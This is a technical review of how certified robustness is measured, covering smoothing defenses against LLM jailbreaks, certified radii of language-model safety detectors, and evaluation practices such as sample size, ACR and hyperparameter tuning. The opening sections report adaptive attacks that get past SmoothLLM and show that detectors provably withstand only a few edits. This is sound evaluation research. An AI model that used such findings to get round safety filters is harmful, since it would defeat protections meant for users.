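Later tests suggest that SmoothLLM's measured robustness depends heavily on the attack used. Robey and colleagues reported that GCG succeeded less than 1% of the time, and that their own adaptive attack did no better. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used a stronger attack with full access to the defense and got past it on 32% to 38% of 50 requests, depending on the model. Some of this difference may come from how success was judged. Chen and colleagues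 counted every response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and Robey and colleagues had found that some judges mistake a model's confused replies to garbled prompts for jailbreaks. But Chen and colleagues think SmoothLLM's random changes hindered their attack's search, so the true robustness could be even lower.

A newer defense relies on a similar assumption. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) alters each copy of the prompt and then repairs it, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing it, before the model answers. The paper proves that the vote blocks an attack with probability at least 1 − ε if each copy draws a refusal with probability at least 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε)/(2N)), where N is the number of copies. For ten copies and an ε of 5%, the required refusal rate is 89%. The proof is sound, but it doesn't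 show that the refusal rate will stay that high under a new attack. Without a set of permitted changes over which the rate provably holds, the result isn't a certificate in the sense used for images.

### Edit-distance certificates

Huang and colleagues' 2023 method, RS-Del, needs no assumption about how attacks behave. It makes many copies of a text, deletes each word or byte in each copy with probability p, and takes a majority vote of the labels the classifier gives the copies.

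Suppose an attacker substitutes r words. With probability pʳ, the random deletions remove all r of them, and what remains is the same as if the attacker had done nothing. The attacker can therefore lower a label's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ. A label with share μ on the original text keeps its majority as long as μ − (1 − pʳ) is above one half, which gives a certified radius of

r = log(1.5 − μ) / log p, rounded down.

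Huang and colleagues proved that insertions and deletions can't do more damage than substitutions, so the radius covers any mixture of r edits. As with images, the program estimates μ from a sample, and the certificate has a stated failure probability.

Even a unanimous vote can't certify more than log(0.5)/log p edits, where p is the deletion rate. This allows 6 edits at a rate of 90% and 13 at 95%. The table shows these limits beside the results from *CERT-ED*, which extended the method to classifiers with more than two labels and tested it on English text. For each dataset, Huang and colleagues highlighted the best of three deletion rates.

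| Texts | Average words | Deletion rate | Largest possible radius | Median radius | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 38 | 80% | 3 | 2 | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 231 | 90% | 6 | 2 | 93.5% | 88.3% |
| Spam (Spam-assassin) | 228 | 90% | 6 | 6 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 90% | 6 | 6 | 99.2% | 98.3% |
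| Unreliable news (SatNews) | 385 | 95% | 13 | 8 | 94.2% | 92.1% |

The classifier can recognize a spam message from a tenth of its words, but film reviews are harder to classify because a single "not" can reverse the reviewer's verdict. The failure probability in these tests was 5% per text, 50 times the usual value for images.

Computer files allow many more edits. In the 2023 tests on malware detection, a deletion rate of 99.5% gave a median radius of 137 bytes and reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 96.5%. The detector had 91% certified accuracy at a radius of 128 bytes. That radius is useful because Huang and colleagues found that 83% of the matches made by one set of malware-detection rules depended on fewer than 128 bytes. But the median radius was only about 0.06% of the file's length, and four of the six published attacks they tried made far more edits than the method could certify.

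*AdaptDel* adjusts the deletion rate to the length of the text, because longer texts can lose a larger share of their words and remain recognizable. An attacker who adds or removes words can therefore change the rate, so Huang and colleagues had to prove a new bound that allows for this. They report that the number of texts covered by the median certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That would be only four or five more edits at the rate in the *CERT-ED* results, where a radius of 8 edits covers about 10⁵⁵ texts, or nearly seven orders of magnitude per edit.

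### How many edits a safety detector can withstand

Chen and colleagues also certified jailbreak defenses without assuming that attacks are fragile. These defenses were safety detectors built from language models, which score randomly altered copies of a prompt for harmfulness. The table gives the average number of substitutions each detector provably withstands on 50 harmful requests, when the random changes affect 10% of tokens or, as in SmoothLLM, 10% of characters.

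| Model behind the detector | Certified tokens | Certified characters |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.02 | 2.25 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.86 | 3.24 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.54 | 3.16 |
| GPT-4o | 2.02 | 3.84 |

A separate test of suffix attacks kept the first ten tokens of each prompt fixed, added padding at the end and altered 25% of the rest. The Llama-3-8B detector withstood an average of 6.41 token substitutions or 5.26 character substitutions in that region. The suffixes in Robey and colleagues' data averaged 95 characters, so the proven protection falls far short of the attacks it is meant to stop.

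Even these radii depend on a very sensitive detector. It flags a prompt if the altered copies' average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, reaches 0.000046, so one copy in about 22,000 with the maximum score would be enough. When Chen and colleagues raised this threshold to 0.1 in six of their test settings, the average certified radius fell to zero. They chose the threshold using harmless prompts, but caution that this doesn't give an independent estimate of the detector's false-alarm rate. As with erase-and-check, someone could improve the guarantee by making the detector flag more prompts, so a reader needs both the threshold and a false-alarm rate measured on other prompts to judge it.

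The meaning of the text also limits the radius. If replacing three words makes a harmful request harmless, a detector that still flags it after any three substitutions is wrong about the harmless version. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that, on average, the requests stay harmful when any 2.12 tokens are replaced, only slightly more than the GPT-4o detector's certified 2.02. Longer prompts leave more room for improvement. When the researchers repeated each request five times, the estimated limit rose to 14.6 tokens, but the best certified radius reached only 6.84.

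## Choosing the test images and the summary number

Chen and colleagues averaged their certified radii over only 50 prompts. Small test sets are common in certification because each certificate takes so much computation. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for a small CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that, at that speed, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. That is about two months for one classifier at one noise level. So researchers usually certify a sample and then summarize the results in one or two numbers. Either step can mislead readers even if every certificate is true.

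### Which images to certify

Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) follows their practice and specifies every 100th ImageNet validation image and every 20th CIFAR-10 test image, starting with the first. This gives 500 images from each set.

Cohen and colleagues report certifying the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images. But *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) notes that their released code uses only 500, and reports accuracy very similar to theirs on the same 500. If the published figures come from 500 images, their sampling error is more than four times what a reader would assume.

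Other papers use different samples. Delattre and colleagues used 500 ImageNet and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) used 512 from each. Voráček and Hein, who call 1,000 images common practice, sorted CIFAR-10 into two classes and took the first 500 images of each. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used 1,000 random ImageNet images and the whole CIFAR-10 test set. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) used 250 random ImageNet images, each from a different class, so it covered a quarter of the 1,000 classes. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) used 500 random CIFAR-10 images and 100 random ImageNet images. Researchers who train networks for deterministic certificates normally report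 on the whole test set, as Kaulen and colleagues do.

Researchers who test on "randomly selected" images can draw several samples and choose which to report, unless they fix the random seed in advance. Following a rule that other papers have already adopted, such as "every 20th image", removes that choice. If a classifier's true certified accuracy is 50% and someone certifies ten random samples of 500 images, the best result will typically be about 53.4%. There is no evidence that anyone has reported the best of several samples in this way. Certifying all ten would take ten times the computation, but a few votes per image would be enough to find a promising sample with much less.

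A fixed sample can also be unusually hard or easy. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* certified the same models on 200, 500 and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and accuracy on the 200 was about two points lower than on the larger sets. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about half the time.

### Sampling error and claimed leads

If a classifier's true certified accuracy is p, its result on n random images has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.5 and n = 500, this is about 2.2 percentage points, so about 95% of samples give a result within 4.4 points (1.96 standard deviations) of p. Taking images at a fixed stride gives about the same error unless the order of the images follows a pattern.

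| Images | Example | 95% margin at 50% certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues | ±9.8 points |
| 250 | ImageNet, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* | ±6.2 points |
| 500 | ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues | ±4.4 points |
| 1,000 | ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues | ±3.1 points |
| 10,000 | CIFAR-10, Kaulen and colleagues | ±1.0 point |

The margin of error for a difference between two methods is larger if each ran on its own sample. With 500 images each, it is about ±6.2 points. In their main ImageNet result, Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, against 57.0% for the best earlier method, a gap well outside that margin. At radii of 1.5 and 2.0 they were 1.7 and 0.9 points behind the leading method, which is too little to show which method is better.

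Hedayatnia and colleagues claim the best CIFAR-10 result at radius 0.75, with 54.6% against an earlier paper's 51.9%. Their figure has a margin of error of 4.4 points, so the 2.7-point lead could easily be luck.

Running both methods on the same images reduces the problem, because an easy sample then helps both. What matters is how many images only one of the two methods certifies. At radius 1.0, Hedayatnia and colleagues lead a method that they reran themselves by 3.8 points, or 19 images out of 500. If both ran on the same 500 images, and the new method gained 19 and lost none, luck would be a very poor explanation. If it gained 60 and lost 41, the lead would not be significant at the usual 5% level. The cutoff is at about 85 disagreements in total. On ImageNet, their lead at radius 0.5 is 74% to 68%, which is six images out of 100. That would be significant only if the new method certified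 every image that the old one did. (The new method leads at all six ImageNet radii, but these are not six independent tests, because they share the same images.)

### Which images count in the denominator

Certified accuracy is the percentage of all tested images that are classified correctly and certified as robust, so misclassified images, abstentions and timeouts all count as failures. Removing any of them from the denominator raises the percentage without new proof. Suppose a verifier is run on 1,000 images, of which the network misclassifies 100. Of the other 900, the verifier proves 600 robust, finds counterexamples for 100 and runs out of time on 200.

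| Images left out | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600/1,000 | 60% |
| Misclassified | 600/900 | 67% |
| Timed out | 600/800 | 75% |
| Both | 600/700 | 86% |

True robust accuracy is between 60% and 80%, depending on how many of the 200 unresolved images are robust. Leaving timeouts out of the score rewards less careful verification. With a shorter time limit, the verifier might finish only the 300 easiest proofs and find 20 counterexamples. The score would then rise to 300/320, or 94%, which is higher than the network's true robust accuracy could be. Gowal and colleagues avoided this by counting unresolved images as attackable.

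Measuring accuracy over only some of the test inputs can be useful, for example to show how often a certified prediction is correct, but readers also need the accuracy over all inputs. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026), whose models predict an angle, reports both. At a radius of 0.15, its method had a certified accuracy of 95% over all inputs, while two other methods had 2% and 39%. All three methods were right nearly 100% of the time on the inputs that each certified, so readers given only that figure would have missed the difference.

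Averages over a subset can be even less informative if the method being tested selects the subset. Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the vote, so that certifying an image takes one run instead of thousands. Over whole test sets, their certified accuracy is within 0.84 points of ordinary smoothing. They also compare average radii on "boundary" images, for which a method's lower bound on the top label's share is between 0.5 and 0.75. Their method and ordinary smoothing both average 0.08 on two datasets and 0.03 on the other two, and they take this as a sign that their radii aren't inflated. But the definition of the subset almost guarantees the match. A method that scattered its bounds evenly between 0.5 and 0.75, with no regard for the truth, would average 0.325σ, which also rounds to 0.08 and 0.03 at the noise levels they used. (Their formal guarantee doesn't depend on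 this comparison.)

### Average certified radius

Average certified radius, or ACR, appears to avoid the need to choose a radius. It is the mean certified radius over the test set, with misclassified images and abstentions counted as zero. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, because in a test set of n images, an image with certified radius R adds 1/n to the height of the curve from 0 to R, and so R/n to the area.

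Sun and colleagues want researchers who use randomized smoothing to stop using ACR. They begin with a proof that a useless classifier can have an ACR as large as anyone likes. Take a test set with K classes and a classifier that always returns the most common one. It is right on at least 1/K of the images. Every vote is unanimous, so with N votes and failure probability α, each of those images gets the largest possible radius, σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)). Therefore

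ACR ≥ (σ/K) Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and the right-hand side grows without limit. To exceed a target M, it is enough to have N > ln α / ln Φ(MK/σ). (The paper's appendix prints this ratio upside down, but the argument holds.)

The constant classifier's ACR grows very slowly with the number of votes, N. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1 and the usual 100,000 votes, it is 0.38, and matching the 0.534 of ordinary Gaussian training would take about 150 million votes per image. Raising σ increases it much more easily. Noise doesn't affect a constant classifier, so its ACR rises in proportion to σ. At σ = 2.3 it reaches 0.88 with the usual 100,000 votes, which is higher than every CIFAR-10 result in Sun and colleagues' paper. Comparing methods only at the same noise level removes this advantage.

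ACR can also rank two classifiers differently depending on N. In Sun and colleagues' example, σ is 1 and the test set has two equally common classes. One classifier always gives the same answer, and the other returns the right label on 90% of the noisy copies of every image. The last row of the table applies the same formulas to the usual number of votes.

| Votes per image | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, 90% classifier |
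|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

The lead in ACR changes twice between 50 and 200 votes. After that the constant classifier stays ahead, because its radius keeps growing while the other's can't exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. So the classifier that is wrong on half of the images gets a higher ACR than the one whose smoothed version is right on all of them.

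Papers differ in N, the number of votes. Hedayatnia and colleagues used 10,000 votes and report an ACR of 2.886 on handwritten digits at σ = 1. With 10,000 votes the ACR can't exceed 3.20, so the number of votes lowers their figure, and it isn't comparable with an ACR from 100,000 votes.

### Why easy images dominate

ACR depends on p, the share of an image's noisy copies that get the right label, but the same increase in p adds more radius when p is already high. The radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), which rises by 2.5σ per unit of p near 0.5, by about 37σ at 0.99 and by about 2,500σ at 0.9999. Sun and colleagues note that raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76. The first change corrects nine noisy copies in a thousand for an image that was already certified, while the second certifies an image that the classifier had always got wrong. Raising p from 0.1 to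 0.49 adds nothing, because the image still has no certificate.

The extra radius on the easy image is real, and someone who expects large attacks may want it. But under ACR, one image with a radius of 2 and another with no certificate count as much as two images with a radius of 1, and few users would accept that. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system that has a high ACR but never learns some people's faces.

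To test whether this preference had affected training methods, they measured the average gradient size for easy images (p above 0.5) and for hard ones. The size of the gradient determines how strongly an image changes the network's weights. With σ = 0.5, the ratio of easy to hard was 0.45 for Gaussian training and 4.28 for CAT-RS, which had the highest ACR of the earlier methods.

They then tried to raise ACR deliberately by concentrating on easy images, with three changes to Gaussian training:

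- Partway through training on CIFAR-10, the program permanently discards images whose p is below 0.4 or 0.5. This left 91% of the training set at σ = 0.25, 80% at 0.5 and 58% at 1.0.
- It picks the remaining images more often the larger their estimated radius.
- It replaces random noise with noise of the same ℓ2 size that fools the network, so that easy images still have something to teach it.

On ImageNet, they skipped the second change to save time. The table gives the resulting ACR. SmoothMix, like SmoothAdv, trains on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier.

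| Dataset and σ | Gaussian training | Best earlier method | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 0.486 | 0.562 (CAT-RS) | 0.564 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 0.562 | 0.757 (CAT-RS) | 0.760 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 0.534 | 0.815 (CAT-RS) | 0.844 |
| ImageNet, 0.25 | 0.476 | 0.532 (SmoothAdv) | 0.529 |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 0.733 | 0.846 (SmoothMix) | 0.842 |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 0.875 | 1.071 (CAT-RS) | 1.042 |

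Sun and colleagues' method has a clear lead only on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0. When they repeated the training three times at σ = 0.25, the average ACR was 0.5613, slightly below that of CAT-RS. On ImageNet, their method achieved between 85% and 97% of the best earlier method's improvement over Gaussian training. A tie is enough for their argument, because it means that a method that deliberately discards part of its training data does as well as methods that took several years of research.

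The gain at large radii comes with lower accuracy at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, ordinary accuracy fell from 51.5% with Gaussian training to 42.0%, while certified accuracy at radius 2.0 rose from 6.0% to 20.6%.

Discarding hard images did not always lower accuracy, though. When Sun and colleagues tested each change separately at σ = 0.5, discarding raised ACR from 0.525 to 0.627 and also raised accuracy at every radius, including ordinary accuracy. The noise search raised ACR more, to 0.701, but lowered ordinary accuracy. At σ = 1.0, discarding lowered ordinary accuracy by almost five points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ACR can hide neglect of hard images, but weaker evidence that neglect explains most of the gains in ACR.

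### How much the field relied on ACR

Sun and colleagues' survey of four leading conferences from 2020 to 2024 included 13 smoothing papers. Ten of them customized the model and claimed the best result. Eight of those ten reported ACR, and seven of the eight did not improve certified accuracy at every radius. Sun and colleagues conclude that these seven based their claims on ACR alone.

That conclusion is a little too strong, because a paper can also claim the lead at particular radii, as Carlini and colleagues did without using ACR. The survey doesn't list their paper among those that claimed the best result, although their abstract makes that claim. Including it would make the count seven out of eleven, still a majority.

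### What to report instead

Sun and colleagues advise fixing a radius first and comparing methods there, which assumes that N and α are fixed too. Where N may vary, they propose publishing the distribution of p over the test images, measured with many votes. Anyone can then calculate the expected certified accuracy with fewer votes, without running the network again. For example, with σ = 1, N = 100 and α = 0.01, certifying a radius of 0.5 takes a p of at least 0.81. For their own CIFAR-10 model, 31.6% of images reach that level, so that is its expected certified accuracy.

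At a single noise level and a large N, this distribution contains the same information as the curve of certified accuracy against radius, since each value of p corresponds to one radius. Sun and colleagues explain how to convert published curves to this form. By their standard, one model is better than another only if it has at least as many images above every value of p from 0.5 to 1. Many pairs of models cannot be ranked this way. At σ = 0.5, their own model has the highest ACR but is the worst of those compared for p below 0.75.

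They also concede that the field has progressed at large radii. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0 and radius 2.0, CAT-RS certifies 19.3% of images, compared with 6.0% for Gaussian training. A summary based only on small radii would not show this improvement.

Sun and colleagues presented their critique at the ICML conference in July 2025, but researchers still use ACR. Two months later, Hedayatnia and colleagues claimed a new best ACR as one of their main results, and *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses both ACR and certified accuracy as main measures. Practice in 2026 is mixed. *CEAR* (2026), a paper on combining several networks, reports certified accuracy at a series of radii.

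Li adds the median certified radius, which a few very large radii can't pull up. However, for one model and dataset, the medians at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 are 0.456, 0.913 and 1.826, each exactly the largest radius that 200 votes allow. These medians therefore depend on σ and N and show little about the model except that the votes were unanimous for at least half of the inputs counted. On another dataset, only 7% of records have the right label and a radius of at least 0.05, yet the median is 0.082. A median that counted failures as zero would be below 0.05, so this one must either leave out failures or include certified wrong answers.

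*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* also uses ACR, under another name, when it picks one noise level for each method by maximizing the area under the certified-accuracy curve. (The paper uses "ACR" to mean absolute certified accuracy.) Applied to Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, that rule would select σ = 0.5 for Gaussian training and σ = 1.0 for CAT-RS. At radius 0.25, Gaussian training would then appear better, with 57.6% certified accuracy against 40.2%, although CAT-RS is slightly ahead when each method uses its best noise level for that radius.

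## Tuning a method and comparing it with earlier ones

A paper on certified training usually claims that a particular network has a certain certified accuracy and that the method used to train it is better than earlier methods. A sound verifier can settle the first claim but not the second, because the comparison also depends on how well somebody trained the networks that represent the earlier methods.

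Every training method has hyperparameters, which are settings that researchers choose before training begins, such as the learning rate or the weight α that MTL-IBP gives to its interval loss. Researchers tune a method by training networks with different settings and keeping the best. They have more reason to do this carefully for their own method than for a competitor's. An undertuned competitor makes a new method look better than it should, much as a weak attack makes a defense look stronger than it is. Checking the certificates won't reveal this problem, because they are true however well each method was tuned.

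### Retraining the earlier methods

Training and verifying networks takes so much computation that papers often copy their competitors' results from the original publications. Mao and colleagues object that the copied results were obtained with different verifiers and time limits, and that researchers have consistently tuned the methods too little. For CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues retrained six methods in one program, using the same network design, initialization, verifiers and time limit for all of them. They also tried a range of settings for each method.

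Mao and colleagues also found mistakes in how earlier programs handled batch normalization, a step that rescales each neuron's values by their mean and spread over a batch of training images. Some programs split a large batch into parts to save memory and then rescaled each part by its own statistics, which defeats the purpose of a large batch. Others used one set of statistics for the ordinary loss and another for the attack, so the two parts of training effectively dealt with different networks, and mixing them made no sense. These mistakes can make a method look worse than it is, though they can't make a certificate false. Mao and colleagues point out that one may find them only by reading the code closely.

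The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. CROWN-IBP, an older method, tightens the interval bounds with linear ones at the network's output. TAPS uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest, and STAPS combines TAPS with SABR's small boxes.

| Method | Ordinary accuracy, published | Ordinary accuracy, CTBENCH | Certified accuracy, published | Certified accuracy, CTBENCH |
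|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84% | 67.49% | 52.85% | 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52% | 67.60% | 53.97% | 57.11% |
| TAPS | 75.09% | 74.44% | 61.56% | 61.27% |
| SABR | 79.24% | 77.86% | 62.84% | 63.61% |
| STAPS | 79.76% | 77.05% | 62.98% | 64.21% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11% | 78.82% | 63.24% | 64.41% |

CTBENCH reports 55.99% certified accuracy for plain interval training (IBP), 3.14 points above the published 52.85%. About half of that gain may be due to the verifier, because the published figure came from an incomplete verifier and CTBENCH used a complete one. On CTBENCH's network, interval bounds alone certify 54.22% of the images.

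Mao and colleagues say that nobody can fully separate the effect of their corrections from that of their tuning, because the corrections made new settings possible. In one example they give, tuning produced nearly all of the improvement. For interval training on handwritten digits at radius 0.3, the published certified accuracy was 93.10%. The same settings in their program gave 93.18%, and better settings gave 93.80%.

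MTL-IBP leads IBP by 10.39 points at radius 2/255 in the published figures and by 8.42 in CTBENCH, about a fifth less. On handwritten digits at radius 0.3, the best newer method's lead over IBP falls from 0.52 points to 0.15, or 15 test images.

### One network or the whole trade-off

IBP is the only method in the table that gained on both measures. TAPS lost on both, and the other four gained certified accuracy but lost ordinary accuracy. This is partly because Mao and colleagues tuned for the highest certified accuracy and treated any gain in ordinary accuracy as a bonus.

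According to Kaulen and colleagues, *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), which introduced MTL-IBP, tuned for the sum of the two accuracies. CTBENCH's MTL-IBP network is 1.17 points better than the original in certified accuracy but 0.12 points worse in the sum. Both measures are reasonable targets, so authors who report a single network can choose the trade-off at which their method looks best.

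Kaulen and colleagues write that most publications disclose neither the goal of their tuning nor the procedure. They don't give a count, but they cite four examples, including the papers that introduced CROWN-IBP, SABR and TAPS.

Their remedy is to compare methods by their Pareto fronts. A network is on its method's front if no other network trained with that method is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Kaulen and colleagues search for the front automatically:

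1. The program picks ten settings at random, trains a network with each, and measures its ordinary accuracy and its certified accuracy. It uses only quick, incomplete verifiers at this stage.
2. It fits two statistical models to the results so far. For any untried setting, they predict the two accuracies and how uncertain each prediction is.
3. It tries the setting with the largest expected improvement to the front, then updates the models and repeats until it has trained 100 networks. It avoids networks that do badly on either measure. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the minimum is 60% ordinary and 40% certified accuracy.
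4. The researchers run the whole search three times with different random seeds and merge the results.
5. They run a complete verifier on the networks on the merged front, skipping near-duplicates.

All methods get the same number of trials, and the tuning ranges are deliberately wide. They include options that later papers had dropped, such as moving gradually from the ordinary loss to the certified loss in interval training. That option mattered a great deal for the two oldest methods. CROWN-IBP reached 76.33% ordinary and 60.94% certified accuracy at 2/255, far better on both measures than either row CTBENCH lists for it.

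The next table shows MTL-IBP's lead over three other methods, in points of certified accuracy. The last column compares the highest certified accuracy on each front.

| Benchmark | Compared with | Published | CTBENCH | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 10.39 | 8.42 | 8.62 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 9.27 | 7.30 | 3.67 |
| | SABR | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
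| | CROWN-IBP | 2.06 | 2.82 | 0.96 |
| | SABR | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 8.22 | 7.91 | 8.85 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 8.16 | 5.59 | 8.47 |
| | SABR | 5.63 | 6.77 | 1.81 |

At the small radii, most of the progress since plain interval training (IBP) remains after retuning. On Tiny ImageNet, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP even grows, because MTL-IBP had been undertuned too. But its lead over CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 shrinks by 60%, and its lead over SABR on Tiny ImageNet shrinks by about two-thirds.

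CTBENCH had missed the improvement in SABR, although its purpose was fair tuning. SABR's most important setting is the size of the small box for which it computes interval bounds. Mao and colleagues mostly kept the published sizes, and the only others they tried were larger. On Tiny ImageNet they used a box with 0.4 times the full radius. Kaulen and colleagues allowed anything from 0.001 to 0.5 and got their best results at 0.001 to 0.002, with 28.86% certified accuracy instead of 20.96%. Those values are at or near the bottom of the range, so a smaller box might do better. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* had also found that SABR catches up after retuning.

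At 8/255, the newer methods never had much of a lead in certified accuracy. MTL-IBP's advantage over IBP is mainly in ordinary accuracy, and that has shrunk too. With both methods certifying about 35% of images, the gap was 5.8 points in CTBENCH and is 3.2 points after the automated search. The older methods are the better choice for someone who wants higher ordinary accuracy at this radius. One CROWN-IBP network has 61.43% ordinary and 28.72% certified accuracy, compared with 59.12% and 28.68% for the SABR network at that end of the front. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

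The fronts also show how easily a single pair of networks could mislead, since an advocate of either method could truthfully publish a comparison that favors it. At 2/255, MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy, 64.61% against SABR's 64.49%. But one SABR network, with 81.96% ordinary and 64.11% certified accuracy, beats an MTL-IBP network with 81.54% and 62.82% on both measures.

Kaulen and colleagues treat a difference from earlier results as significant only if it exceeds 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation they found when they trained each method with three seeds. This test is lenient, because if single runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 0.7. MTL-IBP's 0.12-point lead over SABR is still well below the threshold. AD-CERT's lead over MTL-IBP is also below it once MTL-IBP is retuned. AD-CERT's certified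 accuracy of 65.08% is 0.67 points above CTBENCH's figure for MTL-IBP but only 0.47 above the retuned network's, and the ordinary accuracies of AD-CERT and the retuned network are almost equal.

### Choosing settings on the test images

Tuning requires images on which to compare the candidate networks. The usual advice in machine learning is to set aside part of the training data for this and to use the test images only once, at the end. In certified training, researchers commonly tune on the test images. Mao and colleagues did this, as did Kaulen and colleagues in their main results, although they call the practice "clearly problematic".

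Picking the network that certifies the most test images can overstate how well it will do on new images, even when every certificate and the count are correct. Suppose 100 networks would each certify 64% of new images. On a particular set of 10,000 test images, some will certify more than 6,400 and some fewer, because they fail on different images. Someone who picks the network with the highest count will report more than 64%.

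The size of the error depends on how often the networks disagree. Mao and colleagues counted how many of six CIFAR-10 networks, each trained with a different method, certified each test image at 2/255. Their counts imply that an average pair disagrees on about 15% of the images. At that rate, the best of 100 equally good networks would typically score about 0.7 points too high. Networks trained with the same method probably disagree less, so the error would be smaller.

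Selection also favors lucky training runs. Two networks with identical settings differ because training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order. According to Mao and colleagues, earlier papers trained with three seeds and reported only the best result. The best result is fine for a claim about that one network, since anyone can use it, but it is too high for a claim about the method. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, where the standard deviation across seeds is 0.37 points, the best of three runs would typically be about 0.3 points above the average. For IBP, with a standard deviation of 0.68, it would be almost 0.6 points above.

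Mao and colleagues avoided this by using one fixed seed for everything, but they also tuned with that seed, and their results show signs of it. They report the average over three seeds for six methods on five benchmarks. In 23 of these 30 cases, the certified accuracy in their main table is higher than the average. Without an effect from tuning, one would expect about 15. If the cases were independent, 23 or more would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time. The differences are mostly small, and the largest is 0.67 points, for IBP at 2/255. Using the averages, MTL-IBP leads IBP by 8.68 points at 2/255, so the main finding holds.

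Kaulen and colleagues tested directly how the choice of tuning images affects results. They repeated their search on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the training images, or 10,000, held out for tuning, and used incomplete verifiers to compare the resulting fronts on the test images. At 2/255, tuning on the test images gave a strictly better front for all four methods. At 8/255, it gave a better front almost everywhere. They conclude that earlier evaluations "substantially overestimated performance". However, they show the gap only in graphs, so it is hard to compare with the leads in the table.

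Some of the gap may also come from a difference in the amount of training data. The study used RWTH Aachen University's software library *CTRAIN*, which includes an example of held-out tuning. The example picks the best network from the search and tests it without retraining it on the held-out images. If the experiment worked the same way, the networks tuned on held-out images were trained on 40,000 images and the others on 50,000. The smaller training set would lower accuracy even if selection had no effect. Retraining networks with the chosen settings on all 50,000 images would separate the two causes.

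The fronts had similar shapes under both procedures. Kaulen and colleagues take this as a sign that the ranking of methods may hold even if the absolute figures are too high. That seems plausible when every method gets the same number of trials. It is less likely when authors try hundreds of settings for their own method and copy a competitor's figure, because only their own method then benefits from the selection.

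### How far cost and comparability excuse the practice

Thorough tuning takes a lot of computing time. The searches for four methods on Tiny ImageNet took about 5,400 hours on one graphics processor, or more than seven months, before any complete verification. Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge that such requirements could limit the field to groups with access to large computers. A small group may have to either copy a published figure, which takes no computing time, or leave the comparison out.

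Limited computation can excuse copied figures and short searches, but it doesn't explain tuning on test images, since tuning on held-out training images takes no more computation. The usual reason is comparability with earlier papers. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* tuned on the evaluation images for this reason, and a paper that switched to held-out images on its own would look worse than its competitors for reasons unrelated to its method. This argument is somewhat persuasive when authors copy their competitors' figures. It is much weaker when a study retrains every method, because the study could tune them all on held-out images and report the test-tuned figures separately for comparison with older papers.

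Neither study shows how a perfectly tuned version of each method would perform. Kaulen and colleagues trained each setting only once during the search, so chance could affect which settings reached the front. When they retrained the chosen settings with three seeds, some were worse than others on both measures. Results were also still improving when the search ended. For CROWN-IBP at 2/255, the last 25 of each run's 100 trials enlarged the area under the front by almost 3%.

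Using quick verifiers during the search may have put the newer methods at a disadvantage, because their networks depend most on complete verification. In CTBENCH, the quick verifiers certified 54.57% of images for the IBP network at 2/255 but only 23.31% for the MTL-IBP network, which had the higher certified accuracy under the complete verifier. Kaulen and colleagues compared the quick ranking of the networks on each front with the final ranking. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.76 but was only 0.33 for MTL-IBP at 2/255. Correlations within a front tend to be low because its networks are fairly similar. Still, the search may have discarded some MTL-IBP settings that a complete verifier would have ranked near the top.

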